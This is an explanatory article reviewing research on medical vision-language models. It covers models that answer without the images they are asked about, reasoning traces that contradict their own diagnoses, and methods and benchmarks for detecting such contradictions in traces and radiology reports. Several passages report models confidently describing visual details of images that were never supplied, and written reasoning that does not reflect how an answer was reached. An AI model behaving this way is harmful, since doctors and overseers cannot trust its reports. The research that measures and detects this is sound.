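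These results also don't show that a model ignores the image when it has one. In another test, the researchers replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that matched a different option. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which Gu and colleagues interpret as brittle reliance on learned associations between images and answers. But a model that ignored the image would have repeated its old answers and scored close to zero, whereas GPT-5 chose the answer that matched the new image about half the time. Some of the new images may also have been harder to read, which could explain part of the drop.

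### Whether newer models do the same

The tested models were already outdated when *Nature Medicine* published the study. The newest, GPT-5, was released in August 2025. Later models might notice when an image is missing or rely more on the images they are given.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) partly answer this objection in *Mirage*, which tested slightly newer models. They asked the models questions such as what type of fracture a chest X-ray shows, without attaching an X-ray. Models including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described visual details of the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. On six benchmarks, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images.

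That last figure overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. A model that scores 70% on yes-or-no questions would keep 71% of its accuracy by flipping a coin. The results for MedXpertQA, a difficult medical test with five options per question, are more informative. GPT-5.1 scored 44% without the images and 66% with them, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% and 78%. Without the images, both still scored well above the 20% expected from guessing, but a larger share of Gemini 3 Pro's score depended on them. These questions also include text that can legitimately help.

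Asadi and colleagues saw no difference between the traces that models wrote without an image and ordinary ones. They conclude that neither a model's accuracy nor its written trace can verify that it used the image.

Some later models, but not all, are more cautious when there is no image. In the 2026 study of chest X-rays, Gemma-4-26B declined all questions about whether a finding was present when the image was missing. Mistral-Small-4-119B kept 86% of its correct answers, almost always by answering "no".

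Removing the image lowers the quality of a model's reasoning more than the accuracy of its answers. *OpenMedReason*, a benchmark that scores both, replaced the images with blank ones. Accuracy fell by about a quarter for every model tested, while reasoning scores fell by 30% to 51%. Gemini 3 Flash still answered 55% of the questions correctly, down from 72%. Some of those correct answers must have come with reasoning that didn't support them.

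A model's internal values may reveal more than its text does. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal values of two open models that had been given the image. The classifiers predicted whether the model would have given the same response, in nearly the same words, without the image. On VQA-RAD, simple classifiers were right 72% to 75% of the time about a single response, and about 96% to 97% of the time when they could compare responses to two rewordings of the same question, where guessing would give 50% in either case. But the labels are only a proxy for whether the model used the image, because it may have used the image even if it would have given the same response without it.

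### Summaries in place of traces

Researchers who read a commercial model's trace usually see a summary of it. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page from November 2026, states that the visible text is never the raw chain of thought. A different model writes the summary, and no setting returns the original. Anthropic's current models return the summary only if the developer asks for it. The company's 2025 documentation, *extended thinking*, describes the same arrangement, so it was in place when many of the studies of 2025 models appeared.

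OpenAI similarly doesn't expose the reasoning tokens its models write in addition to the visible answer, but it offers a summary on request, according to its developer guide *Reasoning models*. For o3, the summary can fail to appear, according to a reply in the developer forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*.

The GPT-5 trace that Datta and colleagues read was very probably a summary, so it may have left out a reason for discounting the over-inflated lungs. A summary can also hide a contradiction by omitting a finding that conflicts with the diagnosis.

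Even rare omissions could distort a count. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 of 1,000 full traces contain a contradiction and the summaries hide half of them. In 2% of the other 980, the summary omits the reason why the model set a finding aside. A reader of the summaries would count about 30 contradictions, about 20 of them false. The count would be about 50% too high, even though it missed half of the real cases. Nobody outside the companies can correct for this without knowing how often the summaries omit such sentences.

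Many studies avoid the problem of hidden reasoning by asking the model to write its steps in the reply. But a reasoning model may have settled on its answer in the hidden trace before writing those steps. If the visible steps conflict with the answer, the model has still contradicted itself, and a doctor would have to deal with that, but the conflict is little evidence of how the model reached the answer. With small open models, such as those in the GRPO studies, researchers can read every token.

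Researchers also can't run the editing test when the reasoning is hidden, because they have to control the text the model continues from to place altered reasoning in its output. Anthropic encrypts the full reasoning, and developers have to pass it back unchanged in longer conversations. If they write their own text into an omitted reasoning block, the system ignores it.

### Explaining the over-inflated chest X-ray

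GPT-5's contradiction therefore has three possible explanations, and the published evidence doesn't rule out any of them. The model may have relied on its findings and drawn the wrong conclusion, it may have settled on "normal" before writing them, or the summary may have created a conflict that wasn't in the full trace.

To tell them apart, a researcher would need the full trace and a way to make the model continue from an edited copy. The edit would add the missing inference after the finding, for example "over-inflated lungs are abnormal and suggest airway disease". This sentence is true, so nothing in the image would lead the model to reject it.

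| Explanation | Full trace | Diagnosis after the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse in inference | Reports over-inflated lungs and doesn't withdraw the finding | Changes to an airway disease |
| Answer settled beforehand | Reports over-inflated lungs and doesn't withdraw the finding | Stays "normal" |
| Display effect | Withdraws the finding or gives a reason to set it aside | No contradiction to explain |

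A changed diagnosis would not be conclusive, because the MedGemma results show that added text can overturn an answer the model would otherwise have drawn from the image. The researcher should therefore also measure the probability of "normal" before the model writes its first step. If "normal" was already the most likely answer and the model changed it only after the sentence was added, the error would combine early commitment with poor inference, because the model began with a provisional diagnosis and its own reasoning failed to correct it.

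OpenAI could run this experiment on GPT-5, and anyone could run it on an open model such as MedGemma, starting from unedited traces in which the model contradicts itself. *Position, Not Provenance* already describes most of the method, but it edits the findings and does not test the step from finding to disease.

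## Checking each step of a model's reasoning for contradictions

A contradiction in a reasoning trace is a warning sign even if the written steps did not produce the answer. A person or a program can look for contradictions in four steps:

1. Split the trace into claims that each make a single statement.
2. Label each claim as a finding (what the image or the history shows), an inference (what the findings mean) or a conclusion (the diagnosis).
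3. Compare the claims in pairs, leaving out any that the model has openly withdrawn.
4. Flag each pair that cannot both be true.

Labelling each statement as a finding or a conclusion helps locate the error. If two findings conflict, the model has misread the image or the history at least once. If a finding conflicts with the conclusion, either the finding or what the model inferred from it may be wrong. A radiology report usually keeps findings and conclusions in separate sections, but a reasoning trace mixes them, so labelling a trace takes more work.

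### A worked example

In this invented case, a man with a fever and a cough has a portable chest X-ray in his hospital bed. A model writes seven claims about the X-ray.

| | Claim | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The heart is enlarged. | Finding |
| 2 | There is no fluid around either lung. | Finding |
| 3 | The enlarged heart suggests heart failure. | Inference |
| 4 | Correction: a portable X-ray magnifies the heart, so its size is probably normal. | Finding |
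| 5 | The lower right lung contains a white patch. | Finding |
| 6 | With the fever, the patch suggests pneumonia. | Inference |
| 7 | The patient has pneumonia, with fluid around the right lung. | Conclusion |

Seven claims make 21 pairs. Claims 1 and 4 contradict each other about the heart, but the revision is legitimate because claim 4 explicitly corrects claim 1 with a good reason. The checker drops claim 1, along with claim 3, which depended on it. Of the ten remaining pairs, only claims 2 and 7 conflict. The model ruled out fluid around the lungs and then diagnosed it without saying that it had looked again. The checker flags this pair but can't determine which claim is true.

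Checking even this simple case requires medical knowledge. Pneumonia can fill part of a lung with fluid, so a checker that confuses fluid in the lung with fluid around it would wrongly flag claims 2 and 6. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a checker that can search for medical documents before judging a trace.

Comparing claims in pairs also misses some conflicts among three claims. Suppose a trace contains these three claims: the fluid is on one side only, heart failure always causes fluid on both sides, and the patient has heart failure. Any two could be true together, but all three could not.

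Long traces are harder to check because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of claims. A trace with 47 claims has 1,081 pairs. If a checker wrongly flagged one compatible pair in a thousand, independently of the others, about two-thirds of such traces would get at least one false alarm. The judge in *When Models Learn to Ask Why* limits the number of pairs by comparing only neighbouring steps. That would reduce the 21 comparisons in the example to six, but it would miss the conflict between claims 2 and 7.

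### Language models as checkers

LLM judges can do all or part of this procedure. *PRISM* (2026), which is not specific to medicine, gives a judge the problem, the numbered steps and the proposed answer. The judge marks each step as correct, trivial or wrong. If a step is wrong, the judge also marks any later step that depends on it as wrong, much as the checker above dropped claim 3 along with claim 1. It then checks the final answer separately.

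*ClinHallu* (2026) uses different prompts for steps that describe the image, steps that state medical knowledge and steps that reason from them. Its judge also receives the correct answer and a reference version of the step. This suits comparing models on a benchmark, but a doctor with a new patient would not have either.

A judge that looks for contradictions must tell a real disagreement from a difference in wording. *GRASP* (2026) tested a related skill by asking DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash whether two answers to a question about a medical image meant the same thing. Two physicians labelled 200 pairs of answers and agreed on 179 of them. The judge matched the physicians on 94% of those 179, but on only 78% of the ones with deliberately small differences. In ten of its 11 errors, it labelled answers as different that the physicians considered equivalent. A contradiction checker with the same tendency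 might mistake a rephrased finding for a contradiction.

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) compared a judge with clinicians who assessed whether a chatbot's medical answers were complete. About half of their agreement was coincidental, because they gave different reasons. A judge that looks for contradictions should therefore name the two claims that conflict, so a reader can check them.

### Tests with planted errors

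Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MMErroR*, tested whether vision-language models can recognise an error in a chain of reasoning about an image. GPT-5 inserted one error in each chain, and human reviewers kept 1,997 of the 10,000 chains. About 18% of the chains they kept concern biology and healthcare.

The errors fall into four types: misused knowledge (44%), misread images (32%), misunderstood questions (12%) and faulty reasoning (12%). Only faulty reasoning includes internal contradictions, so the overall scores mostly measure other skills.

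In the first test, the researchers told the models that each chain contained an error and asked them to identify the type of error. Gemini 3 Pro was right 66.7% of the time, GPT-5.2 64.3% and Claude Opus 4.5 61.0%. Random guessing scored about 23%, and human experts scored between 76% and 90%. On the biology and healthcare chains, Gemini scored 64.4% and GPT-5.2 60.5%.

In the second test, the models could also answer that there was no error. Gemini's score fell to 61.4%, GPT-5.2's to 58.5% and Claude's to 55.2%. Every chain contains an error, so a model that always reported one would have kept its score from the first test. As Shi and colleagues acknowledge, the second test penalises missed errors but can't measure false alarms.

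False alarms matter because most traces may contain no contradiction. Suppose 50 of 1,000 traces contain one, and a checker catches 40 of them but also flags a tenth of the other 950 (invented figures). It would raise 135 alarms, 95 of them false. A doctor who had to investigate every alarm might soon start to ignore them.

Shi and colleagues also found that models answered the original question more accurately when they had classified the error correctly. This could be because both tasks are easier when the question is easy. Even so, the result suggests that a model is not good at checking its own work, because it is less likely to notice an error on the questions it can't answer.

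*MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing data on false alarms, though only for text. It has 6,500 medical questions, each with a correct chain of reasoning and a copy containing planted errors of up to three kinds. There are 14 kinds of error in all, including contradictions between steps. Physicians reviewed the chains, and two of them independently labelled a sample, agreeing on about 85% of the steps (kappa 0.69).

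GPT-5.4 did best among 20 models that received only a prompt, with a balanced score of 75.4 out of 100. It detected 79% of the wrong steps but, judging by its scores, also rejected about a quarter of the correct steps in the same chains. It scored 76.1 on chains with a planted contradiction, so contradictions don't seem unusually hard to detect, although some of those chains also contained other errors.

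The share of wrong steps a model detects can be misleading on its own. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, detected 86% of the wrong steps but accepted only 16% of the correct ones. Meditron3-8B, a medical model, detected only 10% of the wrong steps but accepted 96% of the correct ones.

Zheng and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter checker on similar chains. It detected 76% of the wrong steps, slightly fewer than GPT-5.4, but it accepted 95% of the correct ones and raised a false alarm on only 2% of the error-free chains. But the researchers planted the training errors in the same way as the test errors, so the checker might do worse on errors that models make naturally. It found only 25% of the wrong steps in another benchmark, where most errors are mathematical. Even on the medical test, it missed almost half of the cases where a chain skipped a necessary step. A search for contradictions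 would also tend to miss these, because a missing step can't contradict anything.

### Graphs of clinical reasoning

Another approach converts the trace into a graph, with claims as points and the relations between them as labelled links. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (Patel, 2026), a paper from the Structured Data for Health workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, did this for 750 diagnostic traces. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, produced the traces from 50 cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

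GPT-5.4 extracted the graphs. Their points include findings, diagnoses and features that distinguish one diagnosis from another. A link can show that a finding supports a diagnosis or counts against it, or that the model raised or lowered a diagnosis after reflection. In one graph, the model first gave idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, a probability of 60%. It then changed its diagnosis to sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, because nodules and enlarged lymph nodes counted against fibrosis.

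A checker could search such a graph for a final diagnosis that the model's own findings count against. Patel instead compared whole graphs with each other, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Two models' graphs were about as similar when both models diagnosed a case correctly (0.488 on average) as when both were wrong (0.484). Graphs of clinically similar cases were also about as alike as graphs of dissimilar ones (0.475 and 0.472).

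These results are weak evidence about the quality of the reasoning, because the measure depends very little on medical content. Graphs with randomly shuffled labels still scored 0.466, while two extractions from the same trace scored 0.825. About 89% of the score came from the general form of the graphs, and only about 0.3% came from overlap in findings and diagnoses. The measure also compares one trace with another, so two very similar graphs could both contain a contradiction.

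The extraction itself seems more useful. Patel, a physician, checked 30 graphs against their traces and found that 98% of the links were correct and that the graphs captured 95% of the relations stated in the traces.

But the extraction rules could hide an error like GPT-5's, because they require every point to have a link and forbid links that the model did not state. If a trace mentions over-inflated lungs but doesn't relate them to any diagnosis, the extractor may have to leave the finding out, and the graph won't show the contradiction. A graph meant for finding contradictions should keep unconnected findings, since a finding that the model never used may conflict with its diagnosis.

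### Systems that check while they reason

Some systems build checks into the reasoning itself or into the model's training. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MedMMV*, compare claims with a graph of evidence. Their system first drafts several short lines of reasoning. Separate agents extract facts from the patient's notes and the images and search the web for medical background, and the results form the evidence graph. A supervisor then compares each claim with the graph and tells the model to revise or retract unsupported ones, up to three times. Finally, the system scores each line of reasoning and picks the best:

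score = w₁ × support from the evidence + w₂ × coherence − w₃ × number of repairs

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each part counts. The last term favours reasoning that needed few corrections, so it also penalises reasoning that the system was right to correct.

Zang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *A Medical Multimodal Diagnostic Framework Integrating Vision-Language Models and Logic Tree Reasoning*, check claims in groups of three, each with two premises and a conclusion. For example, "over-inflated lungs are abnormal" and "these lungs are over-inflated" together imply "this X-ray is abnormal". A rule-based program gives a valid inference 1, a weak one 0.5, and a contradiction or an unrelated conclusion 0. For K groups, the training penalty is

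logic penalty = (1 / K) × Σₖ (1 − scoreₖ)

A conclusion of "normal" from those two premises would score 0 and so receive the full penalty. This method can catch three-way conflicts that comparing pairs would miss, if the trace states both premises. The system also arranges the groups into a tree that a doctor can inspect.

Khan, Chhabriya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsible Multimodal Medical Reasoning via Context-Aligned Vision-Language Models*, give a small model additional evidence about a chest X-ray, including measurements of brightness and texture, a summary of where another network focused, and medical terms from the radiologist's report. The model must then state its impression, evidence, uncertainty and limitations. Khan and colleagues describe their method as enforcing agreement between the sources, but no step in their published algorithm compares them. The final check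 covers only whether the output follows the required format, avoids definitive diagnoses and includes a safety disclaimer.

MedCausalX, the model in *When Models Learn to Ask Why*, learns to check its first draft. Each training example contains a flawed reasoning chain, a marker that starts verification, and a corrected chain. The researchers create the flaws by moving the box that marks a body part or changing the disease label. The model is supposed to verify its reasoning only when needed. But because every example contains a flawed draft and a correction, it may learn to write both every time.

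| System | Compared with | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence graph, Liu and colleagues | GPT-5 reasoning step by step | Accuracy on MedXpertQA, image questions | 67.9% → 73.6% |
| | | Truthfulness as rated by physicians, out of 5 | 3.49 → 4.36 |
| Logic tree, Zang and colleagues | The same system without the logic penalty | Accuracy on MedXpertQA | 72.3% → 77.1% |
| Context-aligned, Khan and colleagues | Report text alone | AUC (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 0.918 → 0.925 |
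| Adaptive causal, *When Models Learn to Ask Why* | MedVLM-R1, after fine-tuning | Diagnostic consistency | 73.3% → 78.7% |
| | | Hallucination rate | 47.1% → 36.4% |

### How much of the gain comes from checking

The logic tree has the cleanest comparison because the two versions differ only in the logic penalty. It suggests that rewarding valid inferences can improve diagnosis. But Zang and colleagues measured the quality of explanations by how much of their wording matched a reference, and didn't count contradictions. They also found that putting too much weight on the logic penalty made the model satisfy the rules but become less accurate. MedAD-R1 similarly became less accurate when its training put most of the weight on consistency.

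MedMMV's gains are harder to attribute to its supervisor, because the system also drafts several lines of reasoning and searches the web, while the GPT-5 baseline writes a single chain. Liu and colleagues report that removing the supervisor's hallucination detector lowers accuracy by about 8%. But in that experiment the full system scores 67.65%, close to the GPT-5 baseline, and its quality ratings are identical to the baseline's. The figures may have been mixed up, so the 8% is hard to interpret. A blind comparison of the two systems by 27 physicians is better evidence. They found MedMMV more truthful but slightly less informative (3.94 against 4.17).

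The context-aligned system's results provide almost no evidence about the effect of checking. The rise in AUC comes from a simple statistical classifier that Khan and colleagues trained on the extra measurements and the report text, so it doesn't reflect the vision-language model's reasoning. In a separate test, the number of invented medical terms per study fell from 1.14 to 0.25 when the model also received the text of the radiologist's report, and was 0.28 when it received the extra measurements as well. A report that already contains the answer would reduce the number of invented terms even if the system never checked for agreement.

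Of the four, only MedCausalX includes a consistency score in its evaluation. Its accuracy also rose, from 79.1% to 81.2% on average over four sets of medical questions. However, the tested version has 32 billion parameters, while MedVLM-R1 has 2 billion, so some of the improvement may come from size. When the researchers removed the verification markers from MedCausalX and tested it on chest X-ray reports, the share of descriptions that matched the right region fell from 67% to 33%. This suggests that the two-stage format helps, at least for linking text to the image.

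### Coherent reasoning about a misread image

A consistency check can't detect an error that is consistent throughout the trace. If claim 2 in the worked example had reported fluid around the right lung, the checker would have passed the trace even if the X-ray showed no fluid. The same applies to any error cascade. The logic tree would also give a full score to a valid inference from a finding that isn't there.

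Enforcing consistency can turn a correct claim into a wrong one. Suppose an X-ray shows fluid, but MedMMV's image agent fails to detect it and the evidence graph records that there is none. If the model correctly reports the fluid, the supervisor may flag the claim as unsupported and tell the model to retract it. The diagnosis would then be consistent but wrong, and a doctor would no longer see the conflict that could have revealed the error. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes in the graph can spread through the reasoning and that their system can't correct the graph after building it.

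Comparing the findings with the original input can catch some of these errors. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a reasoning chain contains a made-up blood test result, uses it in later steps and still reaches the correct diagnosis. The later steps are consistent with the made-up result, but a checker with access to the patient's notes can detect that the test isn't there. Images are harder to check because the checker has to interpret them itself and may make the same mistake as the model. The image checks in the training reward for *MedAD-R1* have this weakness too.

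A specialised image model might make different mistakes from the model it checks. *CARE* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to outline the relevant part of the image. A second model answers from the full image and the outlined region, and the system discards low-confidence outlines. An optional coordinator reviews whether the answer fits this evidence. With the coordinator, average accuracy on four medical benchmarks rose from 74.9% to 77.5%. The coordinator also chooses which tools to use, so the review may account for only part of the gain. Accuracy didn't improve on SLAKE, one of the four benchmarks.

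Disagreement between repeated runs of a model can point to a doubtful reading even when each trace is coherent. Liu and colleagues took 100 medical questions on which a model's answers varied and ran each one 15 times. When the most common answer changed from one round to the next, the chance of a high hallucination score rose from about 21% to 34%. But repeated runs won't reveal the error if the model misreads the image in the same way every time.

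## Comparing findings with conclusions in radiology reports

Radiology reports are easier to check for contradictions than reasoning traces because radiologists usually write them in two parts. The findings section describes what the image shows, and the impression, also called the conclusion, briefly states what the findings mean.

Comparing a report's findings with its impression can catch what the RadLE study calls "findings-summary discordance", such as over-inflated lungs in the findings and a normal chest in the impression. It can't catch a tumour that was left out of both sections. Checking the report against the image can, but this requires a second reading of the image, which may also be wrong.

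Most of the evidence comes from reports that radiologists wrote. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *ReEvalMed* that many automatic methods for scoring machine-written reports rely on the same six categories of error, including false findings, omissions and wrong locations. None of the six covers internal contradictions. If a model writes that the lungs are clear and then describes a consolidation, such a method may count a false finding but not the contradiction.

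### Planted errors in PET/CT reports

*Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (Warr, Anthony and colleagues, 2026) compares small specialised models with large general ones. A PET/CT scan combines a CT image with a map of where the body takes up a radioactive sugar, which collects in many tumours. The researchers gathered 30,633 reports that 23 radiologists at Oxford's hospitals wrote on cancer patients.

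Hospitals don't routinely label the errors in their reports, so the researchers created errors by using a program to alter the conclusions of real reports while leaving the findings unchanged. The table shows how often simple word-matching rules and the largest specialised model, with 94 million parameters, detected each type of error.

| Planted change to the conclusion | Test reports | Word-matching rules | Specialised model |
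|---|---|---|---|
| Left for right, or the reverse | 1,767 | 53.4% | 96.0% |
| Wrong site, such as "upper" for "lower" | 1,523 | 65.9% | 95.3% |
| Wrong severity, such as "markedly" for "mildly" | 1,698 | 45.0% | 96.6% |
| "No disease" for disease, or the reverse | 512 | 86.5% | 99.0% |
| Conclusion from another report | 3,000 | 64.5% | 99.0% |

The test also included the 3,000 original reports, which the researchers treated as free of errors. A specialised model with only 15 million parameters flagged 94.7% of the altered reports and 5.8% of the originals. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, did best of three general models that received only a prompt, flagging 84.6% of the altered reports and 14.2% of the originals. After further training on the task, Llama matched the small model's balanced accuracy of 94.4%, so its disadvantage came from a lack of training on these reports.

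The specialised models may have learned to recognise the program's alterations as well as real mismatches. To test this, Warr and colleagues left certain pairs of severity words out of the errors planted in the training data. Detection of errors with those words fell by 1.5 to 26 percentage points. The general models were instead sensitive to the prompt. Listing the "inconsistent" option before the "consistent" one raised the share of original reports that Gemma 3 wrongly flagged from 16% to 71%.

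GPT-5's error on the over-inflated chest X-ray is most like the planted errors that replace disease with no disease. The model detected 99% of these, but that rate probably overstates how well it would detect an error like GPT-5's, because the program took the replacement conclusion from another patient's report. Even the word-matching rules detected 86.5% of these planted errors, although they also flagged 23.4% of the original reports.

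Warr and colleagues also found seven test reports in which doctors had later corrected a naturally occurring error. Four of the errors were mix-ups of left and right, two were typing errors and one was an omitted negation. The best specialised model detected only the four left-right errors, and Llama detected three of those and one typing error. Both missed the omitted negation, which can turn "no disease" into "disease".

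### Natural errors in finished reports

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework*, planted no errors. They took 1,000 reports from a public hospital database, with equal numbers of X-ray, ultrasound, CT and MRI reports, and compared three ways of checking them. The simplest gave OpenAI's o3 the whole report and a single prompt. The most elaborate had three steps:

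1. A small model, GPT-4.1 nano, extracts the findings and the impression and discards the rest.
2. o3 looks for a statement that contradicts another part of the report.
3. o3 examines each suspected error again and dismisses it unless every trained radiologist would agree that it is wrong.

Human reviewers confirmed errors in 12 of the 191 reports that the single prompt flagged (6%) and in 14 of the 88 that the three-step method flagged (16%). Extracting the sections without the final check raised the share to only 8%, so most of the improvement came from rechecking each suspected error.

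Many false flags came from reading words too literally. One report described the liver's overall shape as normal and then listed numerous lesions in it. The two simpler methods flagged this as a contradiction, but a liver can have a normal shape and still contain lesions. The three-step method did not flag the report.

Most of the 14 confirmed errors were conflicts between the findings and the impression. In one, the findings located a new nodule in the lower lobe of the left lung, but the impression located it in the upper lobe. In another, the findings reported fluid around both lungs, but the impression reported none, the same kind of conflict as in GPT-5's chest X-ray case. At least four of the 14 errors involved confusing left and right.

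Such slips may have little to do with medical reasoning. A radiologist who dictates "left" for "right" has probably understood the scan, but a model that infers "normal" from over-inflated lungs may not have. So a checker's success with radiologists' slips is limited evidence that it would catch a model's faulty inferences.

The 16% is probably too low, because Kim and colleagues counted typing errors as false flags, along with any suspected error that the reviewers couldn't confirm from the images. The reviewers also read only the flagged reports, so nobody knows how many errors all three methods missed.

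*Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance* (Hartsock, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher share of correct flags. The system processed 638 CT reports that 15 radiologists dictated. Three of its four components sort the findings by body part, and the fourth, a version of DeepSeek-R1, checks the whole report for errors. This fourth component flagged 90 reports, 80 of them for mismatches between the findings and the impression or within one of those sections.

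Two radiologists who had not written any of the reports then reviewed 45 of them, including 41 that the system flagged. They agreed that the system correctly detected a mismatch in 27 reports and wrongly reported a mismatch in 5. This means 84% of the mismatch flags were right, excluding three reports on which the radiologists disagreed. The system raised false flags of any kind in 7 of the 45 reports. In one, it mistook a research coordinator's name for the patient's and reported a conflict between the patient's sex and anatomy.

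If 84% of all 80 mismatch flags were correct, about one report in ten contained a mismatch. Kim and colleagues confirmed errors in only 1.4% of the reports they studied. The reports came from different hospitals, but the standard for what counts as an error probably explains more of the difference. The third step in Kim and colleagues' method excluded any conflict that a radiologist might dispute, while Hartsock and colleagues also counted minor discrepancies. Both radiologists agreed with the severity rating of 28 flags, 22 of which were rated minor.

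The sample included only four unflagged reports, too few to estimate how many mismatches the system missed.

### Checking a report against the image

In November, *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (Cheng, Wen and Lu, 2026) introduced RAD-LINTER, which also uses evidence from the image. An image classifier first scores a chest X-ray from 0 to 1 for each of nine abnormalities. A small language model with 1.5 billion parameters then reads the report and the nine scores, but never receives the image itself.

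The language model looks for three kinds of disagreement:

- **Omission:** the score is high, but the report denies the abnormality or doesn't mention it.
- **Hedging:** the score is high, but the report is uncertain.
- **Contradiction:** the score is low, but the report affirms the abnormality.

A score for the abnormality being tested counts as high if it is above 0.6 and low if it is below 0.2. The test excludes the uncertain scores in between.

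RAD-LINTER flagged 97.7% of the inconsistent report-score pairs and only 0.6% of the consistent ones. A set of rules that looked for keywords, negations and expressions of doubt flagged 85.5% and 24.4%, respectively. Both received the same scores, so RAD-LINTER's advantage came from interpreting the wording better.

Cheng and colleagues designed the test set so that a checker needs both the report and the scores to succeed. An earlier version had errors planted in the text, and a model given only the report scored well on it. They therefore left the reports unchanged and combined two reports with two sets of scores. In the example below, the abnormality is atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung.

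| | High score for atelectasis | Low score for atelectasis |
|---|---|---|
| Report A: "no atelectasis" | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Report B: "atelectasis is present" | Consistent | Inconsistent |

The two sets of scores agree with both reports about the other eight abnormalities. A checker that reads only report A must give the same answer in both columns, so it will be wrong in one. The same applies to a checker that receives only the scores. Cheng and colleagues confirmed that such checkers got exactly half the pairs right. RAD-LINTER got all four pairs right in 94.4% of the 131 groups, and the rules did so in 56.5%.

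A checker could still use a cruder shortcut that combines both inputs. If a report affirms no abnormality but any score is high, the checker can detect an inconsistency without identifying the abnormality. A simple model given only such general clues got 94.0% of the pairs right when report A affirmed no abnormality. When report A affirmed some other abnormality, its accuracy fell to 56.3%, while RAD-LINTER's was 98.3%. RAD-LINTER was evidently matching particular statements to particular scores.

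These controls show that RAD-LINTER compares the text with the scores, but the test doesn't measure how well RAD-LINTER finds mistakes in reports. Radiologists wrote the reports, but each set of scores comes from a different patient's X-ray. A program also labeled which pairs were consistent, using its own reading of the report and the cut-offs for the scores. If RAD-LINTER flags a correct report because the classifier misread an X-ray, the test counts that as a success.

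Three-quarters of the groups concern just two abnormalities, atelectasis and an enlarged heart. The developers also changed their training method after the first version scored between 51% and 59% on this test. They compared the revised versions on other data, but already knew the first version had failed.

RAD-LINTER processes the findings and the impression as one text, and its developers didn't test it on reports whose two sections conflict. Image evidence could be especially useful for such reports, because a reliable score for the abnormality could show which section is wrong.

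### How rare errors affect the value of a flag

Half of the pairs in RAD-LINTER's test are inconsistent, but most reports in a hospital are not. If *p* is the share of reports with an inconsistency, *d* the share of these that a checker flags, and *f* the share of consistent reports that it flags by mistake, then

share of flags that are right = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose a hospital produces 10,000 reports and 2% of them, or 200, contain an inconsistency. At its measured rates, RAD-LINTER would correctly flag about 195 of the 200 and wrongly flag about 59 of the other 9,800. So 77% of the 254 flags would be right, compared with over 99% on the balanced test.

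The table also shows the formula's results for the PET/CT models. Nearly three-quarters of the reports in their test contain a planted error, so almost all flags are correct, even from a model that raises many false alarms.

| Checker | Correct flags on its own test | If 10% of reports are inconsistent | If 2% are inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-LINTER | 99% | 95% | 77% |
| Specialised PET/CT model, 15 million parameters | 98% | 64% | 25% |
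| Llama 3.3 with a prompt | 94% | 40% | 11% |

If 2% of reports contained a mismatch, three in four of the specialised model's flags would be false, even though it is right about 94% of the time on its test. Llama's 11% is close to the 6% to 16% that Kim and colleagues measured on unaltered reports. The formula also helps explain Hartsock and colleagues' better results, since they counted mismatches in about a tenth of their reports.

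RAD-LINTER's 77% depends heavily on its 0.6% rate of false flags, which amounts to one or two mistakes among 262 consistent pairs. If the true rate were 2%, which such a small sample can't firmly rule out, only half of its flags would be right. In Cheng and colleagues' second test, which included reports that two automatic readers had interpreted differently, RAD-LINTER got 93.4% of pairs right. If its mistakes were equally common among consistent and inconsistent pairs, only 22% of its flags would be right in a hospital where 2% of reports were inconsistent.

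In this calculation, a flag is correct if the report disagrees with the classifier. The classifier will be wrong in some of those cases, so the share of flags that reveal an error in the report would be even lower.

False flags are also the main expense. Kim and colleagues estimated that their three-step method would cost $5.58 in model fees per 1,000 reports. Paying people $3 for each flagged report would add $264, of which $222 would be spent on false flags.

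### What doctors catch

Without an automatic check, a doctor has to notice the error. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., *NEJM AI*, 2026) is a randomised trial of how doctors handle wrong advice. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. Each worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

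Physicians with the flawed advice available averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, and their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time. For those with accurate advice, the figures were 84.9% and 90.5%. According to the trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earn reasoning points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against them, and sensible next steps. The score doesn't include how many planted errors they noticed.

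The averages probably understate the harm from a flawed recommendation, because they include three cases with accurate advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three was about 23 points. NEJM Clinician also reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice.

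The only planted error with a published description was invented evidence, rather than a self-contradiction. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a 55-year-old woman with drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The AI's advice suggested ALS instead, and cited a recording of her muscles' electrical activity that the physicians had never received. Such a recording is a normal reason to suspect ALS, so a physician could detect the error by checking the case notes, but not by looking for contradictions within the advice.

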